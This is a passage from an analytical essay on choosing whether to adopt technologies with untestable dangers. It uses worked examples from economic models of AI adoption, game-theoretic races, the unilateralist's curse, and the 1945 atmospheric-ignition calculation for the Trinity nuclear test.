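These results depend heavily on where the knowledge comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster becomes apparent at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, even if none do. They call this a simplification, but a fairly reasonable one, since people can often recognize possible misuses before a technology is widespread. The assumption is plausible for AI-written disinformation, which researchers can study on a small scale, but much less so for a danger that appears only with use. If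 such a technology goes unused for 20 years, the lack of a disaster is no evidence that it is safe, and the probability should still be 20 per cent.

### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people discover many dangers only by running into them. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he attacked "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try anything without first showing that it will do no harm. He argued that this rule stops people from finding out what is harmful and which improvements would make them safer. He preferred many small trials whose failures do little damage, along with general resources such as wealth and knowledge that help people recover from surprises. He accepted that prevention makes more sense for dangers people can predict well.

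The two-period example supports Wildavsky as long as people can stop using the technology. A reversible trial is worth 0.92, compared with 0.72 for waiting, because people enjoy the likely benefit in the first period and still learn the answer. If only use can reveal the answer, waiting is worth 0.18, which makes his case even stronger.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, works out how far this reasoning goes. In his model, if AI is harmful, the chance that people notice during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Adopting it everywhere therefore reveals the answer for certain. If people can then reverse the decision, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the probability of harm is below

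(1 + δ)b/(d + δb),

where b is the benefit per period, d is the harm per period and δ is the value of the second period relative to the first. With the numbers in the example, the limit is 1.9/4.9, or about 39 per cent. Without learning, it would be b/d, or 25 per cent. Between these two figures, people should accept an expected loss in the first period for the sake of what they will learn.

A January 2024 draft of the paper prints the denominator as d − δb, which would raise the limit to 61 per cent. This is a mistake, because at a probability of 50 per cent the trial would have an expected value of −1 in the first period and 0.45 in the second, for a total of −0.55.

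If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes both optimists and pessimists more inclined to start with part of the economy. In Gans's model, someone who expected to learn nothing would adopt the technology everywhere if the probability of harm were 20 per cent. Someone who expected to learn would do better by starting with about 69 per cent of the economy and expanding if no harm appeared, which raises the expected value from 0.38 to 0.43. If the probability of harm were 26 per cent, someone who expected to learn nothing would refuse the technology altogether, while someone who expected to learn would do better by starting with about 47 per cent of the economy.

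In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an opinion piece, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. But in his model, a trial in a tenth of the economy has only a tenth of the chance of revealing the harm, so when adoption is reversible it is always best to adopt AI either everywhere or nowhere. Small trials are worth more if their chance of revealing the harm is more than proportional to their size. Suppose the probability of harm is 50 per cent, which is high enough that a full trial is not worth running. If a trial a tenth as large would reveal the whole answer, it would lose 0.1 on average in the first period and gain 0.45 in the second, so it would be well worth running.

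Laboratory work may reveal even more for its size, but Gans thinks that while it can show a technology's direct effects, it may miss what happens once millions of people change their behaviour in response. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still have broad effects after its release. Gans writes mostly about harms such as lost jobs and misinformation, which society could survive and partly repair, so his argument for speed should be applied to catastrophes only with considerable care.

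Gans also notes that people can prepare to limit the harm instead of trying to learn about it sooner. If preparation cut the harm in the example from 4 to 2, committing now would be worth 1.14 and a reversible trial 1.32. The gap between them would shrink from 0.54 to 0.18, so the ability to learn and stop would matter much less.

### Choosing mistakes that people can correct

Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma of control was to prefer decisions that people can correct. He advised choosing technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to fix, and continuing to look for faults after starting. On this view, building a hundred small power stations one after another is better than building a single huge one, because engineers can change the later stations if the early ones work poorly.

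In the two-period example, this flexibility is worth giving up almost a third of the benefit. An irreversible commitment to a technology with a benefit of 1 per period is worth 0.38, while a reversible version that did the same harm if bad, but brought a benefit of only 0.7 per period, would be worth about 0.40.

People often find it hard to know in advance which decisions they will be able to correct. Manufacturers eventually stopped making chlorofluorocarbons, the coolants that damaged the ozone layer, but the gases already in the atmosphere last for decades, so ending production did not end the exposure. A decision is also easier to correct when there is something to switch to. Gans suggests funding several different designs for AI even if one dominates the market, because otherwise regulators who discover a harm may have no good alternative.

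In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a rule of this kind for AI. A regulator either allows a developer to release a new algorithm immediately or requires a limited trial first. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the algorithm or must withdraw it. They argue that taxing harmful algorithms would work less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes.

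### Speed limits

Some knowledge requires both use and time. A side effect might appear only after thousands of people have taken a drug for years, so a month-long trial with thousands of people could miss it, as could ten years of use by a handful. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm that learns from both use and the passage of time as it expands a technology that nobody can later scale back. Expanding risks locking in a harmful technology, while waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

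One recommendation is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a firm may expand by each date and changes as the regulator learns more. For example, the regulator might let a firm serve up to 1 per cent of the market in the first year. It could raise the cap to 5 per cent in the second year if no harm has appeared, or keep it at 1 per cent if there are worrying signs.

The regulator sets the caps by working out how fast she would expand the technology if she controlled it herself and knew only what she knows now. The firm may know more than she does, but it is more willing to gamble because it suffers less of the harm or keeps more of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants.

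The cap stops the firm from going too fast, but the firm can still choose to go slower. A firm that likes to gamble will slow down only if it has seen something alarming or thinks it may soon see it. Evidence that worries such a firm would worry society even more, so the regulator should be happy to let it slow down.

A regulator also has to keep to her rule once the firm has started expanding. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule that both offers the best guarantee and never gives her a reason to replace it. Their argument also works if people can use the extra time to make the technology safer, for example by developing a vaccine or passing new laws.

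A speed limit is a fairly attractive compromise between a ban and unrestricted use. But the model assumes that harm grows smoothly with the size of the technology, and that the regulator can still act after some harm has occurred. The limit is much less useful if the first serious harm leaves the regulator no chance to respond.

### When bad news causes the disaster

In the cases considered so far, more information never makes people worse off. Someone choosing alone can always ignore what they learn, so free information can't lower the expected value of their best choice. But information can make people worse off if others react to it in a way that causes the disaster.

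*Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026) studies cases such as national bankruptcy and revolution, where people's beliefs can trigger an irreversible collapse. Suppose lenders think there is an 80 per cent chance that a country's finances are sound, and will pull out if their estimate falls below 60 per cent. Without any news, they stay and the country survives. Publishing an accurate audit raises the chance of collapse from zero to 20 per cent, because there is a 20 per cent chance that it will show the finances are unsound and the lenders will leave.

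The effect depends on what people believe at the start. If the lenders had begun at 50 per cent, they would have left if there were no audit, and an accurate audit would have saved the country half the time. Kirk concludes that people in a fragile system may sensibly choose to know less, but this applies only when their present beliefs keep them from doing something disastrous.

Stratospheric geoengineering could create a situation like this. If a government learned after decades of injections that the particles were ruining its harvests, it might force an immediate halt, and the sudden warming could do more damage than the particles had done to the harvests. This is a reason to plan a gradual phase-out before starting, but not a good reason to avoid studying the particles beforehand, because bad findings at that stage would lead people not to start the injections.

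### When small steps teach nothing

Small steps work well when a little use does only a little harm and people notice it in time to stop. With dangers that cannot be tested in advance, at least one of these conditions is often missing.

A harm may appear suddenly above some threshold. Steel beams usually bend before they break, so an engineer who adds weight gradually gets a warning, but a brittle cast-iron beam may break without one. Suppose people plan to expand a technology in ten steps, and there is a 20 per cent chance that one of the steps will cross a dangerous threshold, with each step equally likely to be the one. The first step has a 2 per cent chance of crossing it. After nine safe steps, the chance that the tenth will cross it is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4 per cent. The total remaining danger has fallen from 20 to 2.4 per cent, which is good reason to think the technology is probably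 safe, but the tenth step is slightly more dangerous than the first was.

Someone who takes all ten steps has the same 20 per cent chance of crossing the threshold as someone who expands all at once. Expanding gradually helps only if there is a warning before the threshold, or if people can step back after crossing it.

A harm may also take a long time to appear. Suppose a product makes people ill ten years after they first use it, and the number of users doubles every year. By the time the first users fall ill, about a thousand times as many people have been exposed. Even if the company expanded in modest steps and checked carefully after each one, it would have checked too early to see the harm. To learn from each doubling before starting the next, it would have to wait ten years every time, and ten doublings would take a century, which is longer than most companies or governments would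 wait.

Finally, the first failure may leave no survivors to learn from it, in which case Wildavsky's argument does not apply. Suppose that if the technology in the two-period example is bad, using it even once causes a loss of 100 and rules out any later choice. A trial then yields 1.9 with a probability of 80 per cent and −100 with a probability of 20 per cent, so its expected value is about −18.5. The trial is no better than an irreversible commitment, because nobody could act on a bad result.

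People can still learn by waiting in this case if research can reveal the danger without anyone using the technology. If they had to choose now or never, they should use it only if the probability of catastrophe were below about 1.9 per cent. If waiting one period would reveal whether the technology would cause a catastrophe, they should use it immediately only if that probability were below about 1 per cent. At 20 per cent, waiting is still worth 0.72, provided that nobody else uses the technology in the meantime.

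## When others may go ahead anyway

Waiting protects people only if everyone who could use the technology waits. While one government holds back to study a danger, another may go ahead. People who want to proceed therefore often argue that if we don't build the technology, someone else will.

### "Someone else will build it"

This argument need not rest on self-interest. Suppose a rival will certainly build the technology within a few years, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. We could build it sooner and more carefully, with a 5 per cent chance, and the rival would then give up. Going first would halve the risk, so even someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe should want us to go first.

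The argument has three premises that people often leave unstated: that the rival will succeed, that we lower the total danger by going first, and that our example has no effect on the rival. If any of them is false, not developing the technology may be safer.

| Assumption | Danger if we go first | Danger if we refrain |
|---|---|---|
| All three premises are true | 5% | 10% |
| The rival has only a 40 per cent chance of succeeding | 5% | 4% |
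| The rival builds its own version even if we go first | 14.5% | 10% |
| Our restraint has a 70 per cent chance of persuading the rival to refrain | 5% | 3% |

A rival who works in secret is easy to overestimate. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recall in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The physicist Joseph Rotblat at first told nobody that uranium might make a bomb possible, and spoke up only because he thought Germany was probably working on one. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat, according to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

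The rival can make the same argument about us. Two countries that would both prefer to refrain may then both proceed, each seeing the other's programme as proof that it was right to start its own.

### Two games of restraint

Whether two countries can both refrain from developing a technology depends on what each would gain by going ahead while the other refrains. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by proceeding whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both refrained. In a stag hunt, each player does best by refraining as long as the other also refrains. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither leaves to chase a hare.

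The same technology can produce either game, depending on how dangerous the players think it is. Suppose a country gains 2 units if it alone has the technology, loses 4 if only its rival has it, and neither gains nor loses if both have it. For simplicity, suppose also that each country that proceeds adds p to the probability of a catastrophe in which each country would lose 100 units.

If p is 1 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell, our result comes first:

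| p = 1 per cent | They refrain | They proceed |
|---|---|---|
| **We refrain** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **We proceed** | 1, −5 | −2, −2 |

If p is 3 per cent, it is a stag hunt:

| p = 3 per cent | They refrain | They proceed |
|---|---|---|
| **We refrain** | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| **We proceed** | −1, −7 | −6, −6 |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when p passes 2 per cent. Above 4 per cent, each country should refrain even if the other proceeds.

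In the stag hunt, each country has to trust the other to refrain. If p is 3 per cent, we should refrain only if we think there is more than a 50 per cent chance that the other country will too. If p is 2.2 per cent, we need to be more than 90 per cent sure. Evidence that the technology is more dangerous therefore makes restraint easier, even when we learn nothing new about the other country.

But both countries have to believe that evidence. If we think p is 3 per cent and they think it is 1 per cent, they will proceed whatever we do. If we know this, we should proceed too, although we think the result will be terrible. This is a serious problem when the danger cannot be tested, because no trial can bring the two estimates together.

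The 4 per cent limit also depends on each country adding a separate risk, but some dangers are the same for everyone. If a certain kind of explosion can ignite the atmosphere, the first country to try it will find out, and the second adds no further risk. If we expect the other country to proceed, refraining makes us no safer, so the game remains a stag hunt however large p is. A larger p still reduces the trust we need to refrain, from 57 per cent when p is 5 per cent to about 8 per cent when p is 50 per cent.

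Countries can also change the payoffs. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a risky technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. With p at 1 per cent, a reward worth more than 1 unit would make refraining the better choice for a country whose rival also refrains.

### An experiment with known and unknown thresholds

The economist Scott Barrett applies similar reasoning to climate change in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. He argues that if countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies and value avoiding it enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because no country wants its own emissions to push the world past the threshold.

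In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students at a German university, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost a large sum. Before buying, the students each proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but the pledges were not binding.

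| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

When the students knew the threshold, the game was a stag hunt. Each student went home with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips and €16 if nobody bought any. A student who bought none while the others each bought 15 would save €6 but lose more than €15. In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than promised.

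When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 reduced the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point. Including the 5-cent payment, an expensive chip was worth only 20 cents to the student who paid €1 for it, but €2 to the whole group, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. With the loss fixed at €15, the groups proposed 166 chips on average, promised 158 and bought 77.

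By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth more than €1 to its buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group succeeded when the range was 20 or 30 chips wide, while four in ten did when it was 10. Research that only roughly locates a threshold may therefore do little to increase cooperation.

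A late warning may do even less. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play ten rounds with a threshold between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range increased cooperation, and even then groups did not reliably avoid the loss.

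These experiments are only a rough guide to dangerous technologies. The students all knew that a threshold existed and that crossing it would cause a loss of at least €10, even when they did not know the exact amount. People hope that an untestable danger will turn out to be harmless, but the students could not hope this about crossing the threshold. They also knew how likely each threshold was. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports mixed evidence on whether groups do worse without those probabilities.

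Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of relying on fear of catastrophe. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, an ozone-protection treaty that restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

### Cutting corners to win

Going first is safer only if we stay careful while hurrying to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI.

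Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

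Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and a disaster is now more likely if it wins, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en).

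If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, more teams and greater enmity both make them less careful. Precautions increase with μ, because when teams differ greatly in capability, cutting corners is less likely to decide the winner.

Knowledge also affects the risk. With μ at 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows every capability |
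|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skip safety precautions. If everyone's capability is public, close races become very dangerous. When e is 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 can take no more than 30 per cent of full safety precautions, or a rival that takes none would beat it.

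Adding teams can reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, with μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. In this case only weak teams cut corners, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

The model probably exaggerates the danger when everyone understands that a disaster would be much worse than losing. If a disaster would be ten times worse, e is 0.1, and the risk with two fully informed teams falls from 42 to about 5 per cent. But the model assumes that teams know how much danger they add by cutting corners. When the danger can't be tested, they have to guess, and a team that underestimates it will take fewer precautions and be more likely to win.

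No team in the model can stay out of the race. If one of two teams could, the other would have nobody to beat and could take every precaution. So someone who enters a race to make it safer may make it more dangerous, unless the other team would have been careless even on its own.

### When luck affects the race

The most capable team does not always win, since research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues add this to the model for two countries. If a country's capability minus its safety is k and its rival's is k′, its chance of winning is

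1/(1 + e^(−m(k − k′))).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, but more than 99 per cent when m is 10. When m is infinite, whoever has the better score always wins, as in the earlier model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive, because cutting corners is then more likely to change who wins. They also revise the finding that public knowledge is dangerous. If two countries discover that they are far apart, the weaker one has less reason to take risks, but if they discover that they are close, both may cut corners. In one of their examples, with high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher.

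This suggests that countries should be more open early in a project, when progress depends heavily on luck, and more secretive near the end. That would be hard in practice, because rivals may disagree about how close they are to success. Exaggerated claims of rapid progress can also make a race more dangerous by convincing countries that a small lead will be decisive.

In the model, both countries become less careful if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by running its own tests, because each then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Danger also increases if one government minds a disaster less than the other, since the more cautious government takes fewer precautions to keep up.

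Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases such as the American missile programme of the 1950s, which sped up because the United States wrongly thought it was far behind. They chose these cases to fit the model's categories, so the cases make the model more plausible but do not test it.

A country that is behind does not always race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology, finds that the weaker rival does not use the technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the weaker one is not very capable. The claim that someone else will build it is therefore much less convincing when that rival is far behind.

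### When well-meaning actors decide separately

Even without rivalry, someone could still release a harmful technology. Suppose several laboratories care only about the common good, and any one of them could release a new organism into the wild. Each estimates the value of the release and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. A harmful release will then happen if even one laboratory mistakenly judges it beneficial. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

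Suppose the true value is −1 and each estimate has a random error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single actor will wrongly think the release is good about 16 per cent of the time. If N actors make independent errors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ.

With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine twenty countries that could each start stratospheric geoengineering. If these countries are as prone to error as the five actors, the chance that at least one would start is 97 per cent.

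The curse is worse when people know less. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead would rise from 58 to 84 per cent. If it were 0.5, the chance would be only 11 per cent. Trials normally help reduce errors, so when nobody can test a danger, it is especially likely that at least one actor will badly underestimate it. The curse is weaker if the actors rely on the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, but then they may all be wrong.

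Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. One is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This may resolve the disagreement, but it is risky if the information is itself dangerous, and people often still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

An actor can also ask why nobody else has gone ahead. If the others had the same opportunity and decided against it, his own estimate is probably too high. In one example, each of four actors should proceed only if he estimates the initiative's value at above 1, instead of above 0. This lowers the chance that someone goes ahead with an initiative worth −1 from about 50 to 9 per cent, while an initiative worth +1 still has a 94 per cent chance of happening. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people often overlook this inference and wrongly assume the curse affects every kind of actor.

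Finally, the actors can let a group or an institution decide, even if they privately disagree with the decision. With five actors, a majority vote would approve the initiative worth −1 only about 3 per cent of the time. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until they could discuss the dangers together.

Deference can also block good actions. If all five actors must agree, an initiative worth +1 will fail 58 per cent of the time, because one overcautious actor can stop it. A majority vote would block it only about 3 per cent of the time, but this calculation leaves out prejudices that real groups may share. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whose contemporaries opposed them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people who could have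 leaked them presumably thought doing so would be wrong.

A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, discusses this admission. In the 2016 paper, Bostrom and colleagues had already suggested that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also thought that older societies may have been so deferential that a little unilateral action helped correct this, but that modern scientists, who win prizes for originality, need less encouragement.

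The historical objection is fairly strong for leaks and new ideas, but weaker for technologies that might cause a catastrophe. Nobody can reverse a catastrophe, whereas a group that wrongly blocks a good technology can usually change its mind later, though people may lose a great deal in the meantime. A sensible rule could therefore let people publish unpopular opinions but require wider agreement before they release an organism that might spread around the world.

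### Will someone eventually build everything?

Bostrom's technology completion conjecture seems to support the claim that someone else will build the technology. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg takes the conjecture to be about important capabilities that somebody wants. He therefore thinks it misses the point to object that civilization, with finite time and resources, cannot build every possible machine.

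A better objection is that "eventually" may be a very long time. Charles Babbage envisioned a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s, but most of it wasn't built until 1991, although Sandberg thinks people could probably have made it with the tools of Babbage's time. The argument for going first works only if a rival will build the technology soon. If we have decades, we may be able to learn whether it is dangerous or develop protection against it.

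Restraint can also last longer for some technologies than for others. Sandberg finds that bans work better when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide and enforce the rule. They tend to fail when many people want something they can make cheaply and in secret. No ban he examines was completely effective, so he also recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He suggests that the Americas might have escaped massive pandemics if people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages.

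In 2019 Bostrom published the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and cooperation. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question.

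In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black ball that destroys the civilization that draws it. For example, people might have discovered that they could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Millions of people could then have destroyed a city, and even if almost all of them had refrained, a few would not have.

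Bostrom argues that preventing this might require mass surveillance and much stronger global governance. The journalist Kelsey Piper doubts that universal surveillance would work as well as he hopes, because governments could still enforce laws selectively or criminalize legitimate behaviour. The economist Robin Hanson worries that stronger global governance would reduce competition between political systems, and that there might be no independent country left to correct a global government's terrible mistake.

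Surveillance would also be less effective against untestable dangers than against weapons. Police can stop someone from building a bomb because they know what bombs do. One of Bostrom's own categories covers technologies with a hidden danger, as when a nuclear test unexpectedly ignites the atmosphere. A world government could prevent such a test only if it already had reason to think it was dangerous.

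## Calculation and partial trials in place of a test

The people in charge of the first nuclear test in 1945 had reason to suspect a hidden danger, because three years earlier some of them had wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They tried to calculate the answer. If a calculation like theirs can replace a trial, some developers can show that a technology is safe before anyone uses it.

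### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that a bomb might heat the air so quickly that nitrogen nuclei fused, and the energy they released might heat the surrounding air until it did the same. J. Robert Oppenheimer went to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, and they decided that only further experiments could rule it out. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb's designers a separate laboratory.

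Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work on the atomic bomb, estimated that a chain reaction in the air was very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so he had to rely on theory. The first test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report known as LA-602. A nuclear fire can spread only if newly heated air gains energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates:

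1. **Gain:** When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. Nuclei repel each other, so this happens often only in extremely hot air.
2. **Sharing:** The fragments collide with other nuclei and heat them. The nuclei then pass some of this heat to the electrons around them.
3. **Loss:** Hot electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away instead of heating the air nearby.

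The safety factor is the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain, and the fire dies out if it is above 1. Wherever the three men were unsure of a number, they chose one that made a fire more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react nearly every time they touched. Even then, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, though it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees.

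No bomb could have heated enough air to 100 billion degrees. The report's calculation used a sphere of air 57 metres in radius, wide enough to keep most of the energetic fragments inside. Heating it to that temperature would take the energy from more than a million kilograms of plutonium, even if every nucleus split and no energy escaped. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms (Carr 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*).

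Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they ended their report by calling for more research because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". They also warned that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole atmosphere with radioactivity.

Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory made some of the missing measurements in the 1950s. They used a new accelerator to collide nitrogen nuclei, and found that the nuclei fused less readily than the report had assumed. One of the physicists, Alexander Zucker, said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the data mattered. Nobody could safely test whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but the answer depended on a quantity that physicists could measure safely in a laboratory, although they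 did so only several years after Trinity.

### Compton's "three in a million"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton that included a figure for the danger. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would go ahead only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, writes instead that Compton calculated odds of slightly less than one in three million. Horgan's figure is an estimate of the risk, not a limit on how much was acceptable, and it is nine times smaller.

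Bethe rejected both versions. He told Horgan he had been absolutely certain that the atmosphere would not ignite. He worried only that the bomb's initiator might fail, because he had helped design it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports his view that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities. He had been slightly less definite before the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee, where, according to Time, he called ignition "extremely unlikely".

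Bethe was right that the energy balance doesn't produce a figure like three in a million. If the physics is correct, the air loses energy faster than it gains it and the fire goes out. A probability can only be the chance that the physics is wrong or was misapplied. If Compton did have a number, it must have been a judgement of that chance.

The limit in Buck's story is also less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Someone deciding by expected value could accept that risk only if the loss was less than about 333,000 times the benefit.

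### The calculation that went wrong

The scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, were right about the atmosphere but greatly underestimated the size of the explosion. Bainbridge, the test director, writes in *Trinity* (1976) that they planned for a blast equivalent to 100 to 10,000 tons of TNT and thought 4,000 tons most likely. The actual figure was about 20,000. They had arranged to protect people and buildings from a blast of up to 200,000 tons, so the safety margin easily covered their mistake.

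American scientists made a much more harmful mistake with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. They expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, according to a caption in a 2025 reprint of Bethe's article *1950*. The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. According to *How much risk with first nuclear explosion test?*, a discussion on a physics forum, scientists had thought that only lithium-6 would produce tritium, which fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. Lithium-7 also produced it. FPRI (2015), an American research institute, writes that the designers had claimed this reaction would not be important.

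Fallout from Bravo reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The scientists had used good theory and calculated correctly, but they had left out an important reaction. That kind of mistake could cause a catastrophe in the sense used here, although Bravo itself was not one.

The ignition calculation was better protected against error than Bravo's. Bravo's designers wanted an accurate prediction, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted to know whether ignition could happen, so they exaggerated every number that favored it. But exaggerating the known reactions does not protect against one that nobody has considered. An error as large as Bravo's would have cancelled a safety factor of 1.6, though not the much larger factor at temperatures a bomb could produce.

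### When the argument itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) showed how to allow for such mistakes in *Probing the Improbable*. When an expert calculates that a risk is very small, that figure depends on the argument behind it being sound. But the argument may rest on a wrong theory or model, or contain a slip, such as the misprinted minus sign in Gans's draft on AI adoption. If the argument fails in any of these ways, the figure gives no information about the risk.

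Let A mean that the argument is sound and X that the catastrophe happens. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion, but the argument behind the figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1 per cent if it were wrong. The possibility of error adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the roughly one in a billion from the case where the argument is right. The total risk is therefore about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times what the expert reported.

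Further work on the original calculation would barely change this total. Even if the expert could reduce the calculated probability from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

An obvious objection is that the 1 per cent is itself a guess. It stands for how dangerous the technology would seem to someone who had never heard the argument, and the guess can matter a great deal:

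| Chance that the argument is wrong | Total if the risk is then 10% | Total if it is then 1% | Total if it is then one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 91 million | 1 in a billion |

For many supposed dangers, the last column is the reasonable one. If someone claimed that a new bread recipe would ignite the atmosphere, the bread would be safe even if a physicist made a mistake in refuting the claim. Such a low figure is harder to defend for a danger that leading physicists found plausible enough to investigate in 1942.

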